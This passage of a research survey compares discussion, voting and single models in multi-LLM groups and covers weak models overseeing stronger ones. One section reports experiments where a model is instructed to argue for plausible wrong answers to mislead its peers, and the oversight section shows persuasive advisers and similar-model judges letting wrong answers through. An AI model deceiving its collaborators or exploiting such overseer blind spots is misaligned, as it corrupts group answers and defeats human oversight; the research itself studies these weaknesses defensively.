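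The improvement may depend on the explicit instruction to resist. The researchers also tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-3-Flash with a shorter prompt that only told the stronger model to be low in agreeableness. The group scored 74.2%, compared with 74.4% for the same models with no assigned personality. But Gemini-3-Flash already won about 80% of disagreements in that group, so there was less room for improvement.

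Prompting the stronger model to present its reasoning confidently didn't help either. Its share fell by 3.0 points, compared with 4.1 when it was prompted to be reserved. This counts against the prediction, from research on human groups, that assertive members gain influence regardless of their accuracy. But the confident prompt also included an instruction to announce any change of answer decisively, which may have encouraged the model to change its answer.

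### Copying a partner's way of working

Each model in these groups could answer the exam questions alone. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) used a task that neither model could finish without its partner's information. Two models had to cross a six-by-six maze, each with a map that hid about half of the cells. Together, the two maps showed the whole maze. The models could write to each other however they liked, but they had to agree on every move. The score is the fraction of the shortest route that they had covered by their last valid position, so 1 means they reached the goal.

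Most of the models could solve such mazes alone, so "stronger" here means better at working with a copy of itself. By that standard, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was much stronger than GPT-4.1-mini, since two copies of o3 scored 0.88 and two copies of GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39. When the two models worked together, they scored 0.77 and reached the goal in 52% of mazes if o3 sent the first message, compared with 0.62 and 31% if GPT-4.1-mini did. o3 could veto any bad move whoever went first, but this did not make up for GPT-4.1-mini's opening.

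The difference seems to come from what the first message establishes. When o3 opened, it set out a coordinate system, named the starting position, asked for the missing cells and proposed a move. When GPT-4.1-mini opened, it explained only what the symbols on its map meant. In the transcript that Davidson and colleagues print, o3 then partly copied GPT-4.1-mini's approach. It still suggested coordinates, but it looked only for the next step instead of trying to establish the whole map. GPT-4.1-mini likewise adopted o3's row-and-column notation when o3 had gone first.

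The transcripts are too few to prove that imitation caused the lower score, but a larger analysis is consistent with that explanation. The researchers had models check conversations from 53 pairings for signs of shared understanding, such as agreeing on the start and goal, exchanging maps and merging them. Pairings that did more of this scored higher, with a correlation of 0.69, and the link remained after the researchers controlled for the models' family and strength. Pairings that planned more than three moves ahead also scored higher, but only when the models had first shared what they could see.

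Pairs usually did better when the stronger model spoke first, but not always. Davidson and colleagues publish scores for 33 pairs of different models in both orders. Of these, 25 did better with the stronger model first, six did worse and two did equally well. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

| Stronger partner | Weaker partner | Stronger opens | Weaker opens |
|---|---|---|---|
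| Grok-3-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| o3 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| o3 | GPT-4.1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Gemini-2.5-Pro, which did worse as an opener, tended to write short messages. Two copies of it worked well together, but the researchers suspect that the short messages were harder for other models to follow, which would mean that an opener needs to be explicit as well as capable.

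### Opening or rescuing

If the first message matters so much, a costly model might need to write only that one. Davidson and colleagues tested this by swapping models partway through. In one version, o3 and a weaker model exchanged two, four, six or eight messages, and then a copy of the weaker model replaced o3. In the other, two copies of the weaker model began, and o3 replaced one of them at the same points. The weaker model was GPT-4.1-mini in one set of runs and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite in another.

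A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of both weaker models. The message gave them a notation and a procedure that they could follow on their own. It could not have given them a complete route, because o3 had seen only its own half of the maze at that point. The longer the weaker models had talked before o3 joined, the less it helped.

Davidson and colleagues attribute the weak rescues to imitation, since a model that arrives late joins a conversation with established conventions. The maze's rules could also explain them. Agreed moves take effect at once and stepping into a wall ends the game, so the weaker pair may have made a mistake that o3 could not undo. A fair test would restore the original position at the handover but keep the conversation. The result may transfer best to work such as coding, where early decisions about structure are also hard to reverse.

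### Whose habits prevail in long conversations

A partner's style can also influence a model gradually. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), pairs of models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one assigned to support a proposal and the other to oppose it. Each model also debated a copy of itself, to show where it ends up without another model's influence.

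The researchers converted each message into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and manner, so that similar messages lie close together. They then drew a line from one model's usual endpoint to its partner's and measured how far along that line the model had moved by the last turn. A pull of 0 means the model ended level with its usual endpoint, and a pull of 1 means it moved all the way to its partner's. The dominance score is the partner's pull minus the model's own. It measures whose habits prevail, regardless of accuracy, whereas this report has so far used "dominance" in a sense that does involve accuracy.

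Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, with an average pull of 0.27, and had the highest dominance scores: 0.54 over Nemotron, 0.51 over GPT-4o mini and 0.48 over Gemini Flash. Its score over Qwen 3.5 was only 0.04, with a margin of error that includes zero. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67, but its only partner was GPT-4o mini, so this is weak evidence that it is easy to influence in general. On average, two models ended up 24% closer together than their usual endpoints.

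A model that has more influence overall may not have more influence on every habit. Claude Haiku's partners began to comment more on the conversation itself, which Claude does often. GPT-4o mini moved much further towards Claude than Claude moved towards it, yet it was among the models that most increased their partners' flattery.

Models that adopted their partners' style didn't always adopt their opinions. After each turn, Ko and Geiping asked the models how far they agreed with statements about the topic. GPT, Gemini and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutral positions. Grok 4.1 kept a strongly supportive position throughout, even though it moved about halfway towards its partners by the first measure and had negative dominance scores against Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash and Qwen. Judging influence by the tone of the transcript would therefore overstate how far Grok was persuaded.

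It is still unclear whether the model that leads on style also leads on *correct* answers, because these topics had no right answers and nobody measured the models' ability on them. The maze results suggest that the two are linked when style is part of the method, since a pair can't plan a route without shared coordinates. A shared style matters less on exam questions, where a model could adopt its partner's phrasing but keep its own answer. Testing this would require recording solo answers, final answers and changes in style in the same conversations.

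### When the first answer hides later evidence

The main risk of letting the stronger model speak first is that the group adopts its first error. This can happen even if every member reasons perfectly. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* for two agents who tell each other only which answer they favour.

Suppose Alice and Bob must answer yes or no. There are three clues, b1, b2 and b3, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Alice sees the first and third, and Bob sees the second. The probability that "yes" is right is:

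0.5 + 0.20·b1 + 0.15·b1·b2 + 0.10·b1·b2·b3

If b1 is +1, Alice starts at 70% because the terms that depend on Bob's clue average out to zero, so she says yes. Bob now knows b1 from her answer. His clue moves his estimate to either 85% or 55%, so he says yes either way. Alice therefore learns nothing about b2 and keeps giving the same answer however long they talk. But if b2 is −1 and b3 is +1, the true probability is 45% and the right choice is no. The same happens in reverse when b1 is −1, so the pair makes the wrong choice in a quarter of all cases.

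In this example, Bob can fix the problem by reporting 55% instead of "yes". Alice can then work out his clue, combine it with her own and switch. Language models are less reliable at reporting probabilities. When Shi and colleagues tried this on the maze task, three of the four models did no better stating probabilities than stating moves. Correcting the stated probabilities with a small program trained on 100 other mazes at least doubled the success rate after four rounds. For GPT-5.4-nano, much of that gain came from the program learning that the correct move is nearly always down or to the right, which wouldn't carry over to other tasks.

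### Choosing an order

How much a group loses by anchoring on its first speaker depends on how accurate the other members are. For example, a group might have a stronger model with 90% accuracy and two different weaker models, all answering yes-or-no questions with independent errors. In the extreme case of anchoring, all three give the first speaker's answer.

| How the group settles | Weaker models at 70% | Weaker models at 80% |
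|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the stronger model, which speaks first | 90% | 90% |
| Everyone follows a weaker model, which speaks first | 70% | 80% |
| All answer alone and the majority wins | 87% | 93% |

When the weaker models are 70% accurate, letting the stronger model speak first is the best of these policies, despite that model's errors. When they are 80% accurate, the same policy lowers the group's accuracy by about three points, because the two weaker models could have outvoted the stronger one when it was wrong. The loss would be smaller if the models shared errors, and two copies of one model, as in Xu and colleagues' groups, provide little independent evidence.

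If one model is clearly better and the group must speak in turn, the stronger model should go first. The weaker models should not be told to agree with it, so that they can still object to its errors. If the stronger model must speak last, for example to review drafts from cheaper models, telling it to keep its answer when objections are weak recovers some of the performance lost by going last, but also makes it hold its wrong answers more firmly.

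When the members are closer in ability, a developer can ask all of them for an answer before any of them reads another's, as in the first round of a simultaneous discussion. This requires one extra answer from each later speaker. The models can still defer afterwards, but the weaker models' independent answers will have been recorded before an error by the stronger model can influence them.

On tasks like the maze, the stronger model may help most by supplying the method. It could open by setting out the notation, the known facts and the steps to follow, then withhold its own conclusion until the others have given theirs. This would keep the benefit that o3's opening message gave its partners, but nobody has yet tested the combination on questions with known answers.

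## Choosing between discussion, voting and a single model

Someone with several models can send each question to the best one, take a vote, give better models more weight in the vote, or let the models discuss. Discussion uses the most compute because every model has to read the others' answers as well as write its own. The extra compute is worthwhile only if discussion gets better results than the other methods do with the same number of answers.

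Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) note in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* that new debate methods are often compared only with a single, directly prompted answer. They tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks. No method beat a single model told to reason step by step in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. A vote over one model's repeated answers usually did better still. However, those debates were between copies of one model, and mixed groups might have more to gain.

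### Eighty mixed teams against their own votes

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran the largest matched-budget test of mixed groups in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. They drew 80 teams of three from 19 open models, never putting two models of the same developer and generation on the same team. Each team answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks: arithmetic, school mathematics, a broad exam and commonsense questions. In the discussion, each model wrote one answer in each of three rounds. In the vote, each model wrote three answers without seeing any others, and the most common of the team's nine answers won.

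Discussion scored 88.4% and voting 89.4%, a gap of 1.04 points (95% interval 0.52 to 1.61). On a second set of questions, the gap was 0.93 points. Discussion scored higher than voting in only 83 of the 320 combinations of team and benchmark, but the median difference was zero, so a minority of combinations produced the loss. The table shows where the loss occurred, with models classed as "strong" if they averaged at least 85% alone on the three benchmarks other than arithmetic, and "weak" if they averaged less than 60%.

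| Team | Discussion | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three strong | 93.7% | 93.2% |
| Two strong, one weak | 91.7% | 92.2% |
| One strong, two weak | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| Three middling | 87.0% | 88.2% |
| One middling, two weak | 80.8% | 83.7% |
| Three weak | 75.6% | 76.7% |

In the published scores, the eight of 19 models that meet the strong cut-off averaged 90.5% across the four benchmarks with a single answer each, and 91.0% with a vote over nine of each model's own answers. A strong model with two weak partners therefore did worse than a typical strong model alone, whether the team talked or voted. Teams of three different strong models did better than either. These averages cover all eight strong models rather than the exact members of each team, so differences of about a point mean little.

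When Ferreira and colleagues weighted each vote by the model's solo accuracy on the task, voting's lead over discussion grew from 1.04 to 1.35 points. The lead grew more, from 2.16 to 3.40 points, in teams with two copies of one model and one of another. The accuracies came from the first set of questions, but the lead was also 1.35 points on the second set, so the gain doesn't depend on measuring accuracy on the same questions used to compare voting with discussion.

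The choice of formula mattered more than the decision to use weights. The log-odds rule for yes-or-no questions scored 1.68 points below a plain vote. It gives any model below 50% accuracy a negative weight, so the model's vote counts against the answer it chose, even though such a model may be far better than chance on a question with four or five options. The version for several options avoided this problem but gained less than simple accuracy weights on the three-model teams, perhaps because it treats three answers from one model as independent.

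Discussion sometimes did as well as voting or better. All-strong teams gained 0.44 points from discussion, and five-member teams built from four models did about as well as a vote over fifteen answers. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) found a small advantage for discussion in uniform groups. A debate using six answers beat a vote over five by 0.5 to 1.3 points for four of the five models they tested on text, and trailed by 0.2 for the other. The difference in accuracy at equal budgets is therefore small in either direction, so the choice usually has to depend on time and token use. In Ferreira and colleagues' uniform groups, discussion took 1.6 times as long as voting and used 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly for rereading.

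Technical faults can also produce gaps of this size. Transcripts grow with each round, and some models that reason at length reached their token limit and returned empty answers, which were marked wrong. In the uniform groups, this alone made discussion look 1.84 points worse than voting. With a higher limit, the difference was 0.06 points. Anyone repeating the comparison should count the empty answers before attributing a gap to discussion.

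### How discussion can correct errors and still lose

In the same transcripts, discussion helped more often than it hurt, with 7.6% of all answers changing from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for uniform teams. Copies of one model share many errors, so a uniform team with a wrong majority is less likely to include a model with the right answer.

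These figures compare a discussion with its own first round, which has only three answers, while the matched-budget vote has nine. A discussion can therefore correct more errors than it introduces and still do worse than the vote. Suppose, using invented numbers close to the real ones, that the first three answers give a right majority on 85 of 100 questions. Overturning 64% of the 15 wrong majorities gains about ten questions. If the team also loses 8% of its right majorities, or about seven, it finishes at 88. A team that instead uses its other six answers as more independent votes may reach 89.

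Most of the benefit also comes early. In ten of the mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange of answers and never went above 87.5% in up to five rounds. On commonsense questions, accuracy peaked at 81.0% in the second round and fell to 78.6% by the fifth.

Some of that early gain may not come from the other models. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had teams of Qwen2.5-7B copies either read one another's answers or reread only their own. On hard math word problems, where the model got about 10% right alone, rereading raised team accuracy by 18.2 points and discussion raised it by 16.4. Copies of the same model have little new information to offer each other, so this result is weaker evidence about a weak model that reads a strong one's answers. But before crediting discussion with an improvement, a designer should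 check how much a second attempt alone would have achieved.

### When a right minority can win

More votes can't help if most of the models favour the same wrong answer, since a larger sample only makes that answer more certain to win. Discussion may do better here, because the few members who are right may persuade the rest. Whether they can depends on c*, the threshold in Mansuri and colleagues' model. As before, c is how often a member who disagrees with the visible majority posts the majority's answer anyway, and a is how often it then adopts that answer privately too. Deriving the threshold requires two more probabilities. The first, ρ, is the probability that a member who posts its own answer reconsiders it when everyone it can see disagrees. If only some disagree, this probability shrinks in proportion. The second, r, is the probability that reconsidering leads to the right answer.

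In a large group where nearly everyone is wrong, a small share z of members have the right private answer, and each of them faces a wrong majority. Such a member withholds its answer with probability c, and then stays right with probability 1 − a. Otherwise it speaks up, and then stays right unless it reconsiders and goes wrong, which gives a probability of 1 − ρ(1 − r).

Wrong members can also become right. The right answers they see make up a share (1 − c)z of what their peers post. A wrong member therefore reconsiders with probability ρ(1 − c)z, and ends up right with probability r. Adding the three sources gives the share of right members in the next round:

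z_next = z[c(1 − a) + (1 − c)(1 − ρ(1 − r)) + (1 − c)ρr]

The terms in ρ combine into ρ(2r − 1), which is the net correction rate, γ, so the equation becomes:

z_next = z[1 − ca + (1 − c)γ]

The minority grows if the bracket is greater than 1, which requires (1 − c)γ > ca, or equivalently c < c*, where c* = γ/(γ + a). This version ignores the one-round delay between when a model forms an answer and when others read it. The delay changes how fast the minority grows but not the threshold.

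For example, suppose members always reconsider when everyone disagrees with them (ρ = 1) and reach the right answer 80% of the time (r = 0.8), so that γ is 0.6. If they withhold half of their disagreements and adopt half of the answers they post against their own view, the bracket is 1 − 0.25 + 0.30 = 1.05, and a minority of 5% grows slowly. If they still withhold half of their disagreements but adopt 90% of those answers, the bracket is 0.85 and the minority shrinks, because the threshold for withholding has fallen from 0.55 to 0.40.

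If r is one half or less, γ is zero or negative and no amount of openness will let the minority prevail. Mansuri and colleagues estimated a negative γ in every setting of one benchmark that required members to combine facts from several documents. Discussion still helped a little there. Wrong free-text answers scatter instead of forming one majority, and evidence a member shares stays visible to everyone. The model includes neither effect, and it generally underestimated how often teams recovered.

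It also assumes equally able members who each see at least three others, so it doesn't strictly cover a group of three models or one with a clear leader. It helps a designer distinguish members who hide their disagreement from members who state it and then give in. A better prompt or separate answers may help in the first case, but the prompt is not the problem in the second.

The experiments behind the model also suggest that discussion is most useful when members hold different information. Discussion brought large gains on a benchmark in which each private clue ruled out one wrong option. Voting cannot combine such clues. The gains were small on medical cases, where one decisive finding came with a long description that pointed to a different answer.

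Even then, the members have to share the right clues. Reasoning models tended to post evidence for their own answer and withhold evidence against it. GPT-4o-mini more often helped its team assemble enough evidence, and it gained more from discussion than the reasoning models did, even though its team used the evidence less well. For such tasks, it seems sensible to ask each member for the strongest evidence both for and against its answer.

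### The dispute over mixing models

Zhang and colleagues were sceptical of debate but optimistic about mixing models. They changed four debate methods so that each response came from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-70B, chosen at random. All four mixed methods scored higher than the average of the two versions that used only one of the models, by 2.7% to 8.2%. Three also beat the better of those two versions.

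Li and colleagues had less encouraging results with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared mixed groups with the worst and best uniform groups on three text benchmarks and three that included images. The table shows their averages alongside Zhang and colleagues' result for the simplest debate method. In the "adversarial" method, one model must oppose the other, and in the "assigned" method, each member uses a different way of reasoning.

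| Experiment | Worst uniform group | Mixed group | Best uniform group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, simple debate | 69.9% | 76.7% | 74.3% |
| Li and colleagues, simple, text | 63.6% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Li and colleagues, adversarial, text | 45.9% | 62.4% | 66.2% |
| Li and colleagues, assigned, text | 54.1% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Li and colleagues, simple, images | 29.3% | 61.9% | 62.6% |
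| Li and colleagues, adversarial, images | 27.3% | 49.6% | 46.0% |
| Li and colleagues, assigned, images | 26.3% | 58.3% | 63.2% |

The two sets of results are more alike than the conclusions drawn from them. In both, mixed groups did far better than the worst uniform group and nearly as well as the best one. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that mixing beat the average, while Li and colleagues emphasize that it didn't beat the best. Mixing is therefore a reasonable hedge for someone who doesn't know which model suits the task, but it is less necessary for a designer who can test the models on a few hundred questions.

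In Zhang and colleagues' own results, GPT-4o-mini, prompted to reason step by step, averaged 77.0% alone on nine benchmarks, slightly more than the mixed debate's 76.7%. On the seven benchmarks where voting was possible, a vote over its repeated answers averaged 80.4%, and the mixed debate averaged 80.0%. The debaters were not told to reason step by step, and adding that instruction improved the mixed debates too, so the comparison puts debate at some disadvantage. Still, it gives no reason to prefer the mixture to the better of its two models.

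Neither study compares debate in a mixed group with a vote by the same models. Ferreira and colleagues' teams allow that comparison, and voting gave them the benefit of mixing models without any discussion. On knowledge questions, discussion lifted teams of weak and middling models at least 10 points above their best member in 19 cases. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points with discussion and 16.4 with voting. Part of this gain comes from repetition, because the best member had only one attempt. Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, scored 17% on the broad exam with one answer and 45% with a vote over nine of its own answers.

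Mixing models makes their errors less alike. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, a team built from a single model and discussing the broad exam produced no more variety than about 1.2 independent models would, however many members it had. Mixing Qwen, Llama and Ministral in equal numbers raised that limit to about 1.9. It also raised the limit from 1.8 to 2.9 on mathematics and from 1.2 to 1.8 on graduate science. But a poor model also adds a lot of variety by making different mistakes, so more variety does not necessarily mean more accuracy. The best case for mixing is a vote among models that are about equally good. Three strong models voting together reached 93.2%, while such models averaged 91.0% when each voted over its own answers.

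### When one member misleads

A group may also contain a member that argues for wrong answers, because of an attack or a corrupted source. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, tested whether including a different model can protect such a group. Groups of three models debated for five rounds. In some groups, one member was instructed to choose a plausible wrong answer, argue for it and never hedge. The other two were honest copies of the same model, and the researchers then replaced one of them with an honest gpt-oss-120b.

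The table shows how often at least one honest member ended up with a wrong answer, as a percentage of the questions that every honest member first answered correctly.

| Original members and task | All three honest | One copy misleads | One misleads, gpt-oss-120b joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
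| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The replacement model reduced the losses in all three settings, and on mathematics they fell below those of a uniform group with only honest members. But it was one of the two honest members in the last column, so its own firmness contributed to the result, and the figures don't show how much it protected the other one. It was also probably better at mathematics, at least compared with Llama. The experiment therefore supports replacing a copy with a strong model from another family, but doesn't show whether coming from another family is enough.

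The added model could itself mislead the group. By the last round, the honest members of Llama's group were right 42% of the time without gpt-oss-120b, 71% with an honest gpt-oss-120b and 22% with a misleading one. Given this gain of 29 points and loss of 20, adding the model raises expected accuracy if the chance that it misleads is below 29/(29 + 20), or about 59%.

Nilayam and colleagues calculate their own break-even point from a different measure, the share of changed answers that are wrong. That share was already 89% in the uniform group, so a misleading newcomer could raise it only slightly, and the same formula gives a break-even point of about 98%. The lower break-even point is the safer guide because it reflects the group's final answers.

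When members vote independently, a misleading member can affect only its own vote. This is a strong reason to collect answers separately when a group may include an untrusted model, even if the trusted members discuss the answers afterwards.

### Remedies for groups that talk

Private first answers are the easiest remedy to justify. They require nothing extra in a simultaneous discussion, and they let the designer compare the first vote with the final result. If the first vote is as accurate as the last, the designer can drop the later rounds. Members can also discuss only the questions on which their first answers differ, although this prevents them from correcting an error they all share.

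Mansuri and colleagues found that publishing members' private answers in later rounds helped only one of four models, so these answers are more useful for finding problems than for fixing them. They collected each private answer through a separate request, because a model that has just posted an answer tends to repeat it when asked for its private one. A designer who asks for the public and private answers in one reply will get a different estimate of how often members privately give way.

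Improving how a group selects its final answer may help more than improving how its members behave in discussion. Li and colleagues examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 65 of them, the members reinforced one another's wrong assumptions. In another 17, the right answer appeared during the debate but the final step missed it. The remaining 18 include any in which a correct member gave in to a wrong consensus, along with debates that failed through repetition or faulty formatting. Some of the 65 would have failed without discussion, so that figure doesn't measure the harm it did. The 17 are the most recoverable, since a vote that included early answers, or gave more weight to the member that proposed them, might have saved some.

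Stated confidence has a weaker record. Exchange-of-Thought, one of the methods Zhang and colleagues tested, uses confidence ratings to limit the effect of faulty reasoning. It averaged 73.4% with GPT-4o-mini and 66.5% with Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 74.3% and 69.9% for the simplest debate. The ratings may not explain the lower scores, because the method differs from that debate in other ways, such as giving its members roles. Raw confidence is also hard to compare between models. In the maze experiments by Shi and colleagues, stated probabilities became useful mainly after a small program had learned to correct them. A mixed group should learn a separate correction for each model, using questions with known answers.

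Giving copies of one model different personas is not a substitute for using different models. Ferreira and colleagues assigned small models personas such as a Roman jurist or a chess grandmaster. The most varied sets of personas lowered scores by 2.1 to 4.4 points on commonsense questions and some of the mathematics tests. Sets of near-identical personas lowered scores further, so the drop came from using personas at all.

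Training models on debates could in principle teach them when to yield. But a model rewarded for winning arguments may only become more persuasive, as a small model did in Cheng and You's experiments. A better reward would be the number of peers' answers that a message corrects minus the number it makes wrong. An evaluation should then compare discussion among the trained models with a vote by the same models, since training may simply have made each one better on its own.

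Most products documented by their makers do not use committees of models. Anthropic's adviser pairing, described at the start, involves no vote. It is best compared with the cheap model alone and the strong model alone, at their real prices. It would also help to know how often the cheap model ignores advice, and how often it is right to do so. Matching each job to one model, as OpenAI suggests for Codex, saves money without asking several models the same question, but the job then depends on that model's judgement alone.

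### One model at 90% and two at 70%

In the earlier group of one model at 90% accuracy and two at 70%, a simple majority is right 86.8% of the time on yes-or-no questions with independent errors. A log-odds vote is right 90% of the time, but the stronger model's vote then outweighs the other two combined, so the weaker models add cost without ever changing the result.

The log-odds weights showed that, with four options, the group should use the two weaker models' answer when they agree and the stronger model's answer when they don't. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options, this rule is right 92.2% of the time. Breaking three-way ties at random lowers this to 89.5%, so the whole advantage depends on letting the stronger model break them.

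Shared errors can also remove the advantage. The table shows the same rule under increasingly realistic assumptions about the weaker pair, while assuming that the stronger model's errors are independent of theirs.

| Questions and errors | Stronger model alone | Majority, ties to the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, independent errors | 90% | 87% |
| Four options, independent errors | 90% | 92% |
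| Four options, same wrong answer in 60% of joint errors | 90% | 90% |
| The same, with errors correlated at 0.39 | 90% | 86% |

Kim, Garg and colleagues measured the 60% figure across 71 models, and 0.39 is the average correlation among the nine model judges discussed earlier. Two models from different families may do better than the last row, and two copies of one model will probably do worse.

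To beat the stronger model alone, a group must correct wrong majorities through discussion while rarely overturning right ones. On the yes-or-no questions, the first majority is wrong 13.2% of the time. If the group overturned 63.7% of these wrong majorities, as Ferreira and colleagues' mixed teams did, and never overturned a right one, its accuracy would rise 8.4 points to 95.2%. At the same correction rate, it would fall below the stronger model's 90% if it overturned more than 6% of its right majorities, which a group with two weak members could easily do.

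The sensible default is therefore to use the stronger model alone. If the budget allows more answers, they should come first from that model, then from one of similar accuracy in a different family. Including the two weaker models in a vote is worthwhile only if a test shows that they tend to agree on the right answer when the stronger one is wrong. Discussion is worth trying if the weaker models have information the stronger one lacks, or if the task produces text or plans that can't be counted as votes.

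Even under the favourable assumptions of the second row, the test would need about 600 questions for the 2.2-point advantage to reach two standard errors. The vote and the stronger model would differ in correctness on fewer than 8% of those questions.

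## Using a weaker model to check a stronger one

If a weaker model has only the two models' accuracies to go on, it should always defer to the stronger one. But an overseer that always defers accepts every answer, so it is useless as a check. An overseer adds information only if it is more likely to reject a wrong answer than a right one, so it needs some evidence of its own about each answer.

### What a rejection is worth

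Suppose a stronger model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 of them wrong. An overseer rejects 30 of the wrong answers and 45 of the 900 right ones. Of the 925 answers it accepts, 855 are right, so accuracy rises from 90% across all answers to 92.4% among the accepted ones. Only 30 of its 75 rejections, or 40%, are justified.

The table shows what happens if this overseer becomes more or less deferential, meaning that it needs more or less doubt before it rejects an answer. Its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stays the same in these rows. The calculation assumes that its doubts about right and wrong answers follow two normal curves with the same spread. The last row instead shows an overseer that rejects 8% of answers at random.

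| Overseer | Wrong answers rejected, of 100 | Right answers rejected, of 900 | Accepted answers that are right | Rejections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90.0% | – |
| More deferential | 11 | 9 | 90.9% | 55% |
| As in the example | 30 | 45 | 92.4% | 40% |
| Less deferential | 61 | 180 | 94.9% | 25% |
| Rejects at random | 8 | 72 | 90.0% | 10% |

The best level of deference depends on what happens to rejected answers. If the questions are yes-or-no and the developer flips each rejected answer, the overseer in the example lowers the number of right answers from 900 to 885. Only the more deferential overseer would raise it, to 902. If a reliable reviewer decides the rejected answers instead, the overseer in the example raises the number to 930, with 2.5 reviews for each error found. The less deferential one raises it to 961, with about four reviews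 per error.

The same overseer becomes less useful as the stronger model improves. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers are wrong and the two rejection rates don't change, the overseer rejects 6 wrong answers and 49 right ones. Only 11% of its rejections are correct, and a reviewer who sees mostly false alarms may stop taking them seriously.

### Early tests with debaters and judges

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a less capable judge. Each system would point out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge would not have to find them.

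Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. For comparison, they also tested consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Two opposed debaters |
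|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The adviser defended the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always believed it would have scored 50%. The model judges scored only slightly higher. When the researchers made the adviser more persuasive by generating several arguments and selecting the most convincing, the judges' accuracy fell. The same selection raised accuracy when there were two debaters, because it helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent.

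These judges lacked information but not ability. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) added tasks in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was less capable. Debate again beat a single adviser on every task. But judges weaker than the debaters did only slightly better with a debate than when they answered alone, and sometimes no better.

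Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, as a model normally would. Judges then accepted its answer equally often whether it was right or wrong. In the table above, this corresponds to a judge that rejects answers at random, whatever its rejection rate. When an opponent argued against the adviser, judges accepted slightly fewer right answers and far fewer wrong ones.

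### Training on a weaker model's labels

A weaker model can also supervise a stronger one by labelling its training data. The stronger model may then learn to copy the labeller's errors, and so defer to a model it could outperform. Burns and colleagues (2023) found that the stronger model could instead become more accurate than its labeller, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. The "weak" models, which supplied the labels, were the smaller ones, with 1 to 3 billion parameters compared with 7 to 9 billion for their students. They had already trained on the task, so they were more accurate than the students at first.

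| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Labeller | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the labeller's answers | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct answers | 86.3% |

The students overtook their smaller labellers and closed almost half of the gap between the labellers and students trained on correct answers. Goel and colleagues also examined test questions that the labeller got wrong but a student trained on correct answers got right. Students trained on the labeller's answers were right on 71.9% of these, so they repeated its error on at most 28%. They were also right on 42.2% of the questions that the labeller got right but the student trained on correct answers got wrong. Some of those may be lucky guesses, but the result suggests that the students learned facts from the labeller as well as how to do the task.

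Students gained more on tasks where their initial errors differed from the labeller's. The correlation between error similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy. Students therefore seem to learn more from a labeller that makes different mistakes, but the evidence is weaker than the first correlation suggests.

### Errors that the overseer shares

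Similarity also weakens an overseer's judgement. Goel and colleagues measure it by how far two models' agreement exceeds chance. In the simplest version of their measure, c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent:

similarity = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

Two models with 90% accuracy would match on 82% of questions by chance. If they match on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and the probability they assign to each option.

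Nine models judged written answers to hard exam questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own, and the correlation remained, at 0.35 to 0.65, after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was ten percentage points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions. The judge seems to have accepted many wrong answers from both.

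Kim and colleagues show the opposite error, in which an overseer doesn't defer at all. They marked models' answers against the judge's answers, as if those were correct. This made models weaker than the judge look better than they were, because the judge shared some of their errors. Stronger models looked worse than they were, because they got no credit for correct answers to questions the judge got wrong.

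To see the size of both effects in the 1,000 answers, suppose the questions have four options and the overseer is 80% accurate and accepts only answers that match its own. In the second row, the overseer's errors cluster on the 100 questions that the stronger model misses. It gets 60 of them wrong, and in 60% of these cases it chooses the same wrong option as the stronger model, which is the average rate that Kim and colleagues found.

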